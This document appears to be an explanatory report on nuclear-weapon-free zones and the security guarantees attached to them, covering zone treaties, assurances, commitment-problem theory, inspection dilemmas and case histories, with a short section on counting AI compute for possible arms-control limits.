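# Regional bans on dangerous military capabilities and the guarantees they require

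## What is a weapon-free zone, and what guarantees can accompany one?

A weapon-free zone is a defined territory in which states agree that nobody may make, hold, station or use a specified type of weapon. Most modern experience with these zones concerns nuclear weapons. Five regional treaties have set up nuclear-weapon-free zones since 1967, and Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, has a similar status on its own. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) counts 120 of the world's 195 widely recognised countries as having excluded nuclear weapons from their territory in this way. The zones cover most of the Southern Hemisphere and reach into Central Asia.

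Nuclear-weapon-free zones exist alongside the global Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other member gives up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VII preserves the right of any group of states to conclude regional treaties that assure "the total absence of nuclear weapons in their respective territories". This standard is stricter than the NPT's own, because an NPT member that has no nuclear weapons may still host an ally's, as West Germany hosted American ones, whereas a member of a zone may not.

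The standard definition of a zone comes from the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones in all its aspects* (1975), a resolution (number 3472 B) that passed by 82 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. As quoted in the United Nations' *Overview of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones*, it covers any zone that the General Assembly recognises and that a group of states has freely established by treaty or convention, provided that the treaty

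- defines a "statute of total absence of nuclear weapons", including the procedure for drawing the zone's boundaries, and
- sets up an international system of verification and control.

The conditions do not include a promise from the nuclear powers, whose obligations towards a zone the resolution defines separately. A zone can therefore exist in law before any outside power has promised it anything, as the one in Southeast Asia still does. Guidelines that the UN Disarmament Commission recommended in 1999 follow the same order. Only states within the region should initiate a zone, and the negotiators should consult the nuclear-weapon states along the way to make it easier for those states to sign up to their part later.

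| Treaty or status | Region | Year of signature |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 |
| Treaty of Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 |
| Treaty of Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 |
| Treaty of Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 |
| Treaty of Semipalatinsk | Central Asia | 2006 |
| Nuclear-weapon-free status | Mongolia | 1992 (declared, no treaty) |

Mongolia fits the 1975 definition poorly because it is a single state with no zone treaty. But a UN study from the same period allowed for single-state zones, according to *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Status of Mongolia*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The General Assembly recognised Mongolia's status in 2000. States have also agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of several places where nobody lives permanently: Antarctica (1959), outer space (1967), the seabed (1971) and the Moon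 (1979). Péczeli and Rózsa (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons-Free Zones (NWFZ) and WMD-Free Zones (WMDFZ)*, a teaching unit for a European Union course, judge that states agreed on these places relatively easily but found it much harder to agree on populated regions.

The United Nations is conducting its first comprehensive study of the zones since the 1970s, when only one of the five existed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, convened experts from fifteen states for the study and planned their last session for July 2026. The list of experts includes four from nuclear-weapon states but none from the United States. In *Opening Remarks at Side Event*, Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, attributed the study's timing to the high risk of nuclear use and renewed interest in both existing and new zones. Nakamitsu added that members of the zones continue to call for stronger assurances from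 the nuclear powers. The remarks were made at the NPT's review conference, which ended later that month without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

### The parts of a zone agreement

**Territory.** A zone normally covers its members' land, internal waters and territorial seas, but not the high seas, where freedom of navigation allows nuclear-armed ships to pass. The Treaty of Bangkok also covers continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore in which a coastal state controls the resources. According to Péczeli and Rózsa, this is why no nuclear-weapon state has ratified that treaty's protocol. A zone's boundaries can therefore determine whether outside powers accept any duties. A zone can also cover only part of a country. The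 treaty that settled German unification in 1990 bans nuclear weapons only in the former East Germany.

Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone may not acquire, possess, test or use nuclear weapons, or let anyone else station them on their territory. Each member decides whether ships and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons may visit or cross its territory. All members keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Treaty of Tlatelolco also allowed nuclear explosions for civil purposes, an idea engineers took seriously in the 1960s, but later zone treaties forbid all nuclear explosions, whatever their stated purpose.

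**Duties of outside powers.** The members of a zone cannot bind states that have not joined it, so they attach protocols, annexes that outside powers sign and ratify separately. In one type, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. Another commits countries that administer territories inside the region to apply the ban there. In Latin America, these countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. The treaties for the South Pacific and Africa added a protocol against nuclear testing in the region. A power that ratifies none of these protocols has no obligations under them, but the ban still binds the members.

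**Verification.** Every zone treaty requires its members to accept comprehensive safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Central Asian treaty also requires the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The institutions that support these inspections vary considerably. Latin America has a permanent agency, while the Central Asian states only hold yearly consultations.

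All five treaties run indefinitely but let members withdraw. The protocols protect parties to the treaty, so a state that withdraws gives up its claim to any promises the nuclear powers made in them. That gives members some reason to stay, depending on how much they value those promises.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee, in the broad sense, is any commitment by an outside power or a rival meant to protect a state that gives up a capability. For weapon-free zones, it can be a negative security assurance, a positive security assurance or matching restraint.

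A negative security assurance is a promise not to use, or threaten to use, nuclear weapons against a state that has none. According to NTI's *Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)*, the earliest legally binding example is Additional Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which all five nuclear-weapon states have since ratified. Such a promise does not oblige the power making it to help if somebody else attacks, and it does not cover an attack with conventional weapons.

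A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state that is attacked or threatened. In UN practice the term means only help against nuclear attack or the threat of it. The model case is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 255* (1968), with which the great powers hoped to reassure states that were about to join the NPT. A positive assurance is more demanding than a negative one, because the power that gives it may have to act against another nuclear power. It is still much less than extended deterrence, or a nuclear umbrella, under which an ally undertakes to defend a state with nuclear weapons if necessary. Resolution 255 refers only to "assistance". According to *Negative security assurances*, a fact sheet by the disarmament advocacy group Reaching Critical Will, the NPT's non-nuclear members began to press after 1968 for binding negative assurances, which they felt would protect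 them better.

Matching restraint is a rival's own withdrawal or limitation of forces, given in exchange for a regional ban. The German settlement of 1990 comes close to a pure case. Péczeli and Rózsa quote the clause linking the two sides' steps. Soviet forces were to leave East Germany. After they left, German units belonging to the Western alliance could move in, but without nuclear weapon carriers, and no foreign troops or nuclear weapons could follow them. Each side could see whether the other complied. A troop withdrawal is visible years before any crisis, whereas an assurance about the use of weapons is really tested only during one.

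The nuclear powers have been wary of even the least demanding of these promises. During the NPT negotiations, non-aligned states wanted the powers to pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had no such weapons on their territory. The pledge would not have covered West Germany, which had American warheads at its bases. According to NTI, the United States rejected the idea because it feared that the Soviet Union could then threaten West Germany until the warheads were removed. The objection has outlasted the Cold War in a more general form, which is that a universal and binding assurance would narrow the powers' military options and weaken the nuclear protection they extend to their allies.

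### Political declarations and ratified protocols

The same guarantee can be more or less binding depending on the document that contains it. A political declaration states a government's intentions, which a later government can change. Algeria told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, in 2012 that the powers could withdraw their unilateral statements at any time. A protocol, by contrast, is a treaty. A state signs it and then ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. From then on, a breach violates international law, and the state can leave only on the treaty's terms. France, the United Kingdom and the United States drew this distinction themselves in a joint statement of August 2022, quoted by NTI. They reaffirmed their "existing national security assurances" to NPT members in general, and used the phrase "legally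 binding obligations" for the zone protocols they had ratified.

Two Security Council resolutions show that a solemn text may commit states to very little. In resolution 255, of 19 June 1968, the Council recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state would require its permanent members to act at once, in line with their existing obligations under the UN Charter. It then welcomed "the intention expressed by certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance to any NPT member that became a victim of such aggression. The resolution does not name those states or give them any new duty. Ten members voted in favour, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. India objected to the link with the NPT, arguing that the Charter protects all states, whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

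The UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 984, *Security assurances* (1995), on 11 April 1995, just before the conference that was to decide whether to extend the NPT indefinitely. This time all five nuclear-weapon states sponsored the text, and each had issued a statement with a negative assurance. The Council took note of these statements "with appreciation" but did not make them legally binding. Unlike resolution 255, the new resolution also set out a procedure for responding to a nuclear attack or threat. The permanent members would bring the matter before the Council immediately and seek help for the victim there, other states could send medical or humanitarian aid, and the Council would recommend a way to claim compensation from the aggressor. The Council kept the 1968 wording on military or other direct assistance almost unchanged, again welcoming the intention of "certain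 States" to provide it.

Of the five statements, only China's had no conditions. The other four powers made an exception for a non-nuclear state that joined a nuclear-weapon state in attacking them or their allies, according to Reaching Critical Will's summary.

Governments disagreed openly about the draft's worth at the UN Security Council's *3514th Meeting* (1995), where the vote took place. India's delegate called it discriminatory and "riddled with ifs and buts", and said it fell short of a binding legal commitment. Hungary's delegate saw "genuine guarantees" in it and expected the unity of the five powers to deter an aggressor. Ukraine had joined the NPT four months earlier, after receiving written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in the Budapest Memorandum. Its delegate told the Council that these assurances, with separate statements by France and China, had been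 decisive for the parliament in Kyiv. Ukraine now wanted a universal, legally binding document and a way to monitor whether the powers kept their word.

Ukraine also suggested that the Security Council give up its rule of unanimity in cases of nuclear use or threat. Both resolutions send the victim to the Council for help, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. If one of them were the aggressor, it could block the Council's response to its own attack, and better legal wording would not prevent this.

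Ratified protocols also have gaps. The United States accepted its duties under the Treaty of Tlatelolco on the condition that they would not apply if a member attacked it with a nuclear-weapon state's help, and several powers attached reservations in the South Pacific. Political declarations can still be worth having. Mongolia spent years asking for binding assurances, but the nuclear powers refused to give them to a single country for fear of setting a precedent. In 2012 it settled for parallel political declarations, which Samuel and colleagues rate as weaker than formal assurances but still of some value. Ratification makes a promise harder to take back, but it does not guarantee that a power will keep it under pressure.

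### Compute

Several draft agreements from 2025 and 2026 would place related limits on artificial intelligence through compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most compute comes from AI chips, specialised processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections the chips need to work as one machine. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a chip common enough to serve as a unit of comparison (the "H100-equivalent"), can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> of these steps per second in AI training. If 10,000 such chips run for 30 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, the total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ×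 2.6 million seconds, or about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy data and algorithms while leaving the originals in place, and what people know is just as hard to inventory. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. A handful of firms design the advanced ones, a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch supplier, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Sales and export records can therefore give a first estimate of who owns how many, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws more than 10 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. A chip count shows how much computing a state could do, but an inspector would need some form of access to the data centre or the chips to learn what they are computing.

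## Why would a threatened state want guarantees before it disarms?

A state that gives up a weapon may need years to rebuild it, but a rival can break a promise of good behaviour overnight. The security dilemma is the traditional explanation for why this worries governments. No authority above states can punish an attacker, so each state arms to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack, and they arm in response. All of them may end up poorer and no safer, but the first to stop takes a risk that the others avoid.

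Strategists of the early Cold War thought that enemies could sometimes escape this trap together. The American scholars Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin began *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) from the idea that potential enemies share some interests and can cooperate on military matters. In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) had already urged readers to look beyond disarmament to "the entire area of military collaboration with potential enemies". *The Future of Arms Control* notes that such collaboration need not reduce the level of armament at all. A weapon-free zone, by contrast, bans the weapons entirely for the states inside it and may leave their potential enemies outside fully armed.

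### The commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed why better information might not be enough to secure an agreement between rival states. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But two states that know each other's strength and motives perfectly can still fail to reach it, because one of them expects to be stronger later and nothing will stop it from using that strength to demand more. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Unlike states in a security dilemma, which distrust each other because they cannot read each other's intentions, these states correctly foresee that the side that grows stronger will have good reason to go back on the deal.

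In Fearon's example, German leaders on the eve of the First World War feared the growth of Russian military power and what it would allow Russia to do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to prevent an attack by promising restraint there. But once Russia had become stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise was plainly unenforceable and not worth proposing.

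Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a compact version of the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that two states are dividing a territory worth 1 a year, that a war would destroy a fifth of its value for good, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40 to 70 per cent. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If it waits, it will have to concede what its rival could then get by fighting, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and will keep only 0.44. A state that cares enough about the future fights now. Both sides would do better if the rival took, say, half, but the rival cannot bind itself to stop there. In general, if war destroys a share d of the value and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, a sufficiently patient state fights when

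Δ × (1 − d) > d

If d is 0.2, any rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. As Fearon stresses, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it never expects an attack.

Disarmament causes this kind of shift by agreement. Fearon and Powell both discuss bargaining over sources of military power, mainly territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press further demands. This led to a war that both governments had clearly wanted to avoid. A weapon is like those islands because a state that gives it up has less bargaining power afterwards. A state facing a proposed ban also has an easier option than war, which is to keep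 the weapon and decline to sign.

The size of each concession matters. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's, in which small concessions change the chance of winning a war only slightly and the two states never fight. The stronger state demands a little at a time, and each demand leaves the weaker one indifferent between accepting and resisting. This kind of peace would hardly reassure the weaker state. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession shifts the chance of winning sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass or a river line might. If war destroys a fixed share d of what is at stake, the shift must be at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain, which is the same 25 percentage points as before when d is 0.2.

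Giving up a whole nuclear arsenal is probably closer to losing the mountain pass, since the last few warheads provide most of the deterrence. But most members of today's nuclear-weapon-free zones never had a warhead or a serious programme, so by joining they gave up an option they were unlikely to use, and their bargaining power hardly changed. The commitment problem should therefore matter most when a state has a nuclear weapon, is close to having one, or relies on an ally's.

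Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues that this literature has overlooked an obvious solution. A rising state can give up some of its future strength in advance, which makes its promise credible because it no longer has the means to break it. Chadefaux adds this option to the standard model and finds that war never occurs, however large or rapid the expected shift in power. The historical examples include the Cuban missile crisis, in which the superpowers bargained over missiles that would have strengthened the Soviet position as soon as they became operational. In a less encouraging example, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres along the whole German border on 30 July 1914, but Germany declared war on France four days later.

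Chadefaux identifies several conditions under which bargaining over power can fail. One state may value the future more than the other, or a third country may have a stake in the outcome. Domestic politics can make the necessary concession too damaging. A state may also be unable to give up the military asset without losing something else it values.

Where these obstacles are small, the argument is a good case for matching restraint. A rival that has moved its missiles out of range must bring them back before it can use them, while a negative security assurance leaves them where they are. If the rival will not give anything up, the remaining remedy in Fearon's account is a third party that can enforce the bargain, which a threatened state hopes a guarantor will do.

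### When is a guarantee strong enough?

A simple test can illustrate how these considerations combine. It is a way of organising the question, and nobody could measure its inputs precisely. A state joins a weapon-free zone if

B ≥ [p(1 − g) − q] × L

where

- B is the benefit of joining, such as money saved, trade, or a neighbour's matching renunciation,
- L is the loss the state would suffer if somebody attacked it, in the same units as B,
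- q is the chance of an attack if the state stays outside the zone,
- p is the chance of an attack if it joins and has no guarantee, and
- g is the share of p that a guarantee removes.

Suppose the benefit of joining, B, is 2, the loss from an attack, L, is 100, and the chance of attack if the state stays out, q, is 2 per cent. If joining raises that chance to 3 per cent, the added expected loss is (0.03 − 0.02) × 100 = 1. This is less than the benefit, so the state joins without a guarantee. If joining raises the chance to 6 per cent, the added loss is 4 and the state stays out. A guarantee then changes the decision only if it cuts the chance of attack to 4 per cent or less, so g, the share of the danger it removes, must be at least one third.

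| Chance of attack inside the zone (p) | Share of that danger a guarantee must remove (g) |
|---|---|
| 3% | None |
| 4% | None (the benefit just covers the added risk) |
| 6% | One third |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% |

For a state that fears for its survival, L is so large that the other benefits of joining count for little. If L is 500 instead of 100, the state facing a 6 per cent danger needs a guarantee that removes 60 per cent of it. The requirement never exceeds two thirds, however large L becomes, because a guarantee that strong would return the danger to the 2 per cent the state already lives with. More money or trade is therefore a poor substitute for protection when a government thinks that the state itself is at stake. But if a weapon mainly attracts attack, because rivals would want to destroy it early in a war, p may be lower than q and the state gains safety by giving it up.

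The value of g depends on what the guarantee covers and on whether the state believes it. A negative assurance may be sincere and still remove almost none of the danger, if most of that danger comes from a neighbour's tanks. If a power promises military help that would halve the danger, and the state sees an even chance that the promise will be kept, g is only one quarter, which is less than the third required in the example. Governments will judge these chances partly by how earlier promises turned out.

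### Inspection can create a danger of its own

A ban also needs some way to detect cheating, which inspectors with enough access could in principle provide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to such arrangements, despite the high cost of arming, because access that would expose cheating may also expose the inspected state to attack.

In the model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state can respond to arming by attacking, arming in turn or imposing sanctions, all of which harm both states. A deal avoids this harm, and the watching state gives the other part of its gain as a reward for complying. The deal has to meet two conditions.

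The first requirement is transparency. The chance of detection must be high enough that a state would rather keep its reward than risk arming in secret. The necessary chance depends on how quickly the state could arm and how much the new weapons would change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads matter far more when the limit is zero. Zone treaties require a total absence of the weapons, so they set the hardest kind of limit to check in a technically capable state.

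A state's need for security limits how much access it can give inspectors. They may learn where it keeps its other weapons, how well it guards its leaders or how little ammunition it has. If they learn enough, the watching state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by honouring the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses to let the inspectors in. This is another commitment problem, because the watching state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

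A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough access to deter cheating. Suppose inspections must have at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating each year to deter it, but any with more than a 50 per cent chance would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. No level of inspection would then satisfy both governments, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

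A more surprising result is that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however quickly that state could arm and however slow the response would be. With perfect monitoring, the watching state learns of any arming at once and can respond as well as it could have without a deal, so it loses nothing by agreeing. This reasoning is less reassuring for a state that has dismantled its own weapons, because it may learn of a rival's breakout immediately but have nothing left to respond with.

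Several things make the conflict between the two requirements worse. Inspectors need to search more intrusively for small objects that a state can make quickly at many sites than for large installations that are slow to build. They also need more intrusive searches when a technology has close civilian equivalents, as aircraft factories did in the 1920s and AI chips do now. The conflict also depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with assembling it into a weapon. Production takes place in a few large plants, many of them civilian, whereas assembly could happen at any one of many military bases.

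Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case of a deal that the conflict made impossible. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the office in charge of concealing the programmes, which also organised Saddam's personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misreading contributed to the invasion of 2003. On this account, a credible promise to leave the regime alone, which Washington was not offering, might have done more for inspections than further pressure.

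Inspection can also weaken a guarantee that another state depends on. In the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help protect France against a German attack. When the great powers discussed general disarmament in the early 1930s, France wanted inspections, but British officials feared that inspectors would reveal how low their stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France would have learned that Britain could hardly keep its promise, and the treaty would have lost much of its value. The powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could track without inspectors, but they reached no agreement on land or air forces.

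Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger by redesigning the inspections. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, the two sides settled on narrower access, which led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Under this system, a sensor at a missile factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating might still have gone undetected, but each side considered the remaining risk tolerable.

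Another possible remedy is a neutral inspectorate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency in nuclear-weapon-free zones. This works only if the inspected state trusts the inspectors not to pass what they learn to its enemies, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that they would keep it secret. In the participation test, leaks from inspections raise p, so a state may want protection against that danger as well as against the loss of its weapon.

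Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the settings they studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Those rivalries were therefore important, but inspection may not have been the decisive obstacle in all of them, since the detailed evidence covers only a handful of negotiations.

### Evidence on guarantees and nuclear choices

If the reasoning so far is right, states with strong guarantees should be less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that guarantees significantly reduce their recipients' inclination to proliferate. The quality of the commitment seems to matter too. Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*,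 compared alliances between nuclear and non-nuclear states and found that the protected state was less likely to pursue its own bomb when the alliance was more precise and institutionalised. States protected by such alliances also spend less on defence and enter fewer other alliances, as one would expect if they felt safer.

A guarantee can bring its own risks. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes a threatened state's fear of abandonment, that its protector will stay away when war comes, from the fear it may have of entrapment, that its protector will drag it into a war it would rather avoid. A security commitment can ease the fear of abandonment, and with it the motive for acquiring the bomb. But Reiter argues that the fear of entrapment can lead a state to refuse some kinds of help, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil. In the participation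 test, entrapment partly cancels g, because the guarantee removes one source of attack and adds another.

A state that refuses to host foreign nuclear weapons may lose less protection than expected. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) assembled data on nuclear weapons stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000. Formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks, but stationing the weapons on an ally's territory did little by comparison. This finding is relevant to proposed zones that would include allies of a nuclear power, since those states would have to return the weapons but could stay in the alliance.

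All these studies concern alliances, which offer much more than the negative assurances in zone protocols. The most direct evidence on zones comes from *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* (Fuhrmann and Li, 2008), a working paper on why states ratify zone treaties. It covers all 109 states that were eligible to join one and uses event history analysis, which estimates how various conditions affect the chance that a state will ratify at a given time if it hasn't already. States that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify. States involved in militarised conflict, or with resources useful for a nuclear programme, were less likely to. Fuhrmann and Li found only limited support for the idea that states join because of norms or reputation.

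This pattern fits the participation test fairly well. The assurances in a zone's protocols are worth most to a state that fears the nuclear powers. They don't protect against a hostile neighbour, and a state facing one has more reason to keep the option of acquiring nuclear weapons. States also take longer to join other disarmament treaties that impose a high degree of obligation, according to Onderco and Vignoli's (2025) study of the years 1976 to 2020, *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*.

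The sample of 109 includes only states whose regions already had a zone treaty to join. It leaves out regions where negotiators never completed a treaty, which are mostly the dangerous ones. The results therefore describe the choices of states for which p was probably already low, and they may underestimate how much protection other states would demand.

Studies of alliances have a related problem, selection bias. Great powers tend to protect states that face serious threats, and these are the states most likely to want a bomb. Suppose a guarantee halves the share of threatened states that start a nuclear programme, from 40 to 20 per cent, while only 5 per cent of unthreatened states start one. If every threatened state had a guarantee and no other state did, protected states would appear four times as likely as unprotected ones to seek the bomb in a simple comparison, even though the guarantees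 were working.

The bias can also make guarantees look more effective than they are. A great power may prefer allies that have already decided to stay non-nuclear, or may make their restraint a condition of its protection, so the guarantee is credited with a choice that came before it. Causation can even run from nuclear efforts to guarantees. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees*, a dissertation on great-power commitments, that a state's nuclear efforts can lead a protector to strengthen its commitment. Statistical controls for the level of threat help with some of these problems, but a government's private view of its ally's reliability is hard to measure.

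The raw record of American alliances looks less reassuring than the statistical results. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy in which 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. Five of the 12 hosted many American troops and nuclear weapons: South Korea, Taiwan, France, the United Kingdom and West Germany. The count is a loose measure, because "exploring" falls well short of building a bomb, and only France and the United Kingdom among these five ended up with arsenals. It also doesn't compare the client states with equally threatened states that had no ally. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong guarantee is enough on its own.

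Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a state facing a grave threat can never be sure its ally will still be there in twenty years, so it would like both a guarantee and the bomb. West Germany pursued the bomb from 1954 to 1969 even though it had a formal treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, and physical access to American nuclear weapons. It should have had no interest in the bomb by the standard of Monteiro and Debs (2014), who argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state wants one only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers. In Gerzhoy's account, the United States stopped West Germany by threatening to withdraw its protection if the programme went ahead, while assuring Bonn that the protection would continue if it complied.

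Miller finds the case convincing but sees two gaps in the theory. First, it is unclear how much assurance must accompany the threat. West German interest in the bomb revived after the Johnson administration dropped plans for a jointly controlled nuclear force, even though the troops stayed. Second, it is unclear why allies start programmes if they can expect their protector to punish them. Miller suggests that the United States gained a credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation only in the 1970s, so West Germany may not have seen the pressure coming.

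Gerzhoy's mechanism depends on how much the client needs its patron's military support. It should work on a state that hosts an ally's army and have little effect on one that has only a nuclear power's signature on a zone protocol. An ally that can threaten to withdraw protection over a nuclear programme can also threaten to withdraw it over trade or military spending, and each such threat gives the protected state another reason to doubt that help would come. Dalton (2026) describes pressures pushing the United States and its allies towards more transactional relationships, and examines what would follow if Washington accepted "friendly proliferation", the acquisition of nuclear weapons by its own allies.

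## Which nuclear-weapon-free zones were agreed without guarantees from the nuclear powers?

Most governments that joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone did so before all the nuclear powers had promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. Each nuclear power makes that promise by ratifying a protocol to the zone's treaty, and the date it does so is separate from the dates when the region's states signed the treaty and when the treaty entered into force. Four of the five treaties entered into force before any nuclear power had ratified the relevant protocol.

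| Treaty | Signed | In force | Powers that had ratified the non-use protocol by then | Powers that ratified later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America) | 1967 | From 1968, state by state | None | UK 1969, US 1971, France and China 1974, Soviet Union 1979 |
| Rarotonga (South Pacific) | 1985 | 1986 | None | Soviet Union and China 1988, France 1996, UK 1997 |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia) | 1995 | 1997 | None | None |
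| Pelindaba (Africa) | 1996 | 2009 | France, China, UK | Russia 2011 |
| Semipalatinsk (Central Asia) | 2006 | 2009 | None | France 2014; UK, Russia and China 2015 |

The United States has ratified only the Latin American protocol. It signed the South Pacific and African protocols in 1996 and the Central Asian one in 2014. The Obama administration sent all three to the Senate, which has not approved them. Spector and Ohlde (2005) point out in *Negative Security Assurances* that, under customary international law, a state that has signed a treaty must still not act to defeat its object and purpose. They consider this obligation stronger than a political declaration but weaker than a ratified promise.

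### Latin America

The Treaty of Tlatelolco formally made its ban depend on guarantees. It takes effect only when every state in the region has ratified it, the outside powers have ratified its protocols, and the members have concluded safeguards agreements. But any state may waive these conditions for itself, and most did so when they ratified. The ban therefore took effect country by country from 1968. Britain was the first nuclear power to ratify the promise not to use nuclear weapons against members, in 1969, and the Soviet Union was the last, in 1979.

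Brazil and Chile ratified in 1968 and 1974 without waiving the conditions, so the treaty did not apply to either of them until 1994, when Argentina also ratified. The five powers had all made their promises fifteen years earlier. Some of Brazil's other conditions were still unmet in 1994; Cuba, for example, had not ratified. But Argentina and Brazil had the most advanced nuclear programmes in the region, and each worried more about the other than about a nuclear attack from outside. They joined after both had returned to civilian rule and had agreed, in 1991, to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Most Latin American states had little to give up and did not need to wait for the powers' promises, but those promises were not enough for Argentina and Brazil, which had more to give up.

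Even under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the nuclear powers' commitments are not fully settled. Several of them attached statements on how they interpret the treaty, and Samuel and colleagues found that OPANAL, the agency that oversees it, still raises these statements with them.

### Australia, New Zealand and the treaty of Rarotonga

The main grievance in the South Pacific was nuclear testing, which France was still carrying out in Polynesia. Australia proposed a zone, and eight states signed the treaty on the island of Rarotonga in August 1985. The Soviet Union and China ratified the non-use protocol within three years. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign it until March 1996, two months after the last French test. The zone therefore had no promise from the three Western powers for its first decade, even though they were the ones with forces and territories in the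 region.

Australia was already an American ally under the 1951 ANZUS pact, in which Australia, New Zealand and the United States each undertook to act to meet the common danger if anyone attacked one of them in the Pacific. Australia wanted both the alliance and a South Pacific nuclear-free zone. The zone treaty allowed this because it let each member decide whether to accept port visits. Australia continued to admit American warships without asking what they carried, and it kept the joint bases that supported American nuclear forces. Vanuatu considered the zone treaty too weak and did not sign it for ten years.

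New Zealand joined the same treaty but made the opposite decision about ships. Its Labour Party won the 1984 election after promising to keep out ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not get the assurance it needed to admit one. Early in 1985 it turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. American officials feared that other allies would follow, and in August 1986 the United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand. New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law the next year, and later governments of both main parties have kept it. An American warship visited again in 2016.

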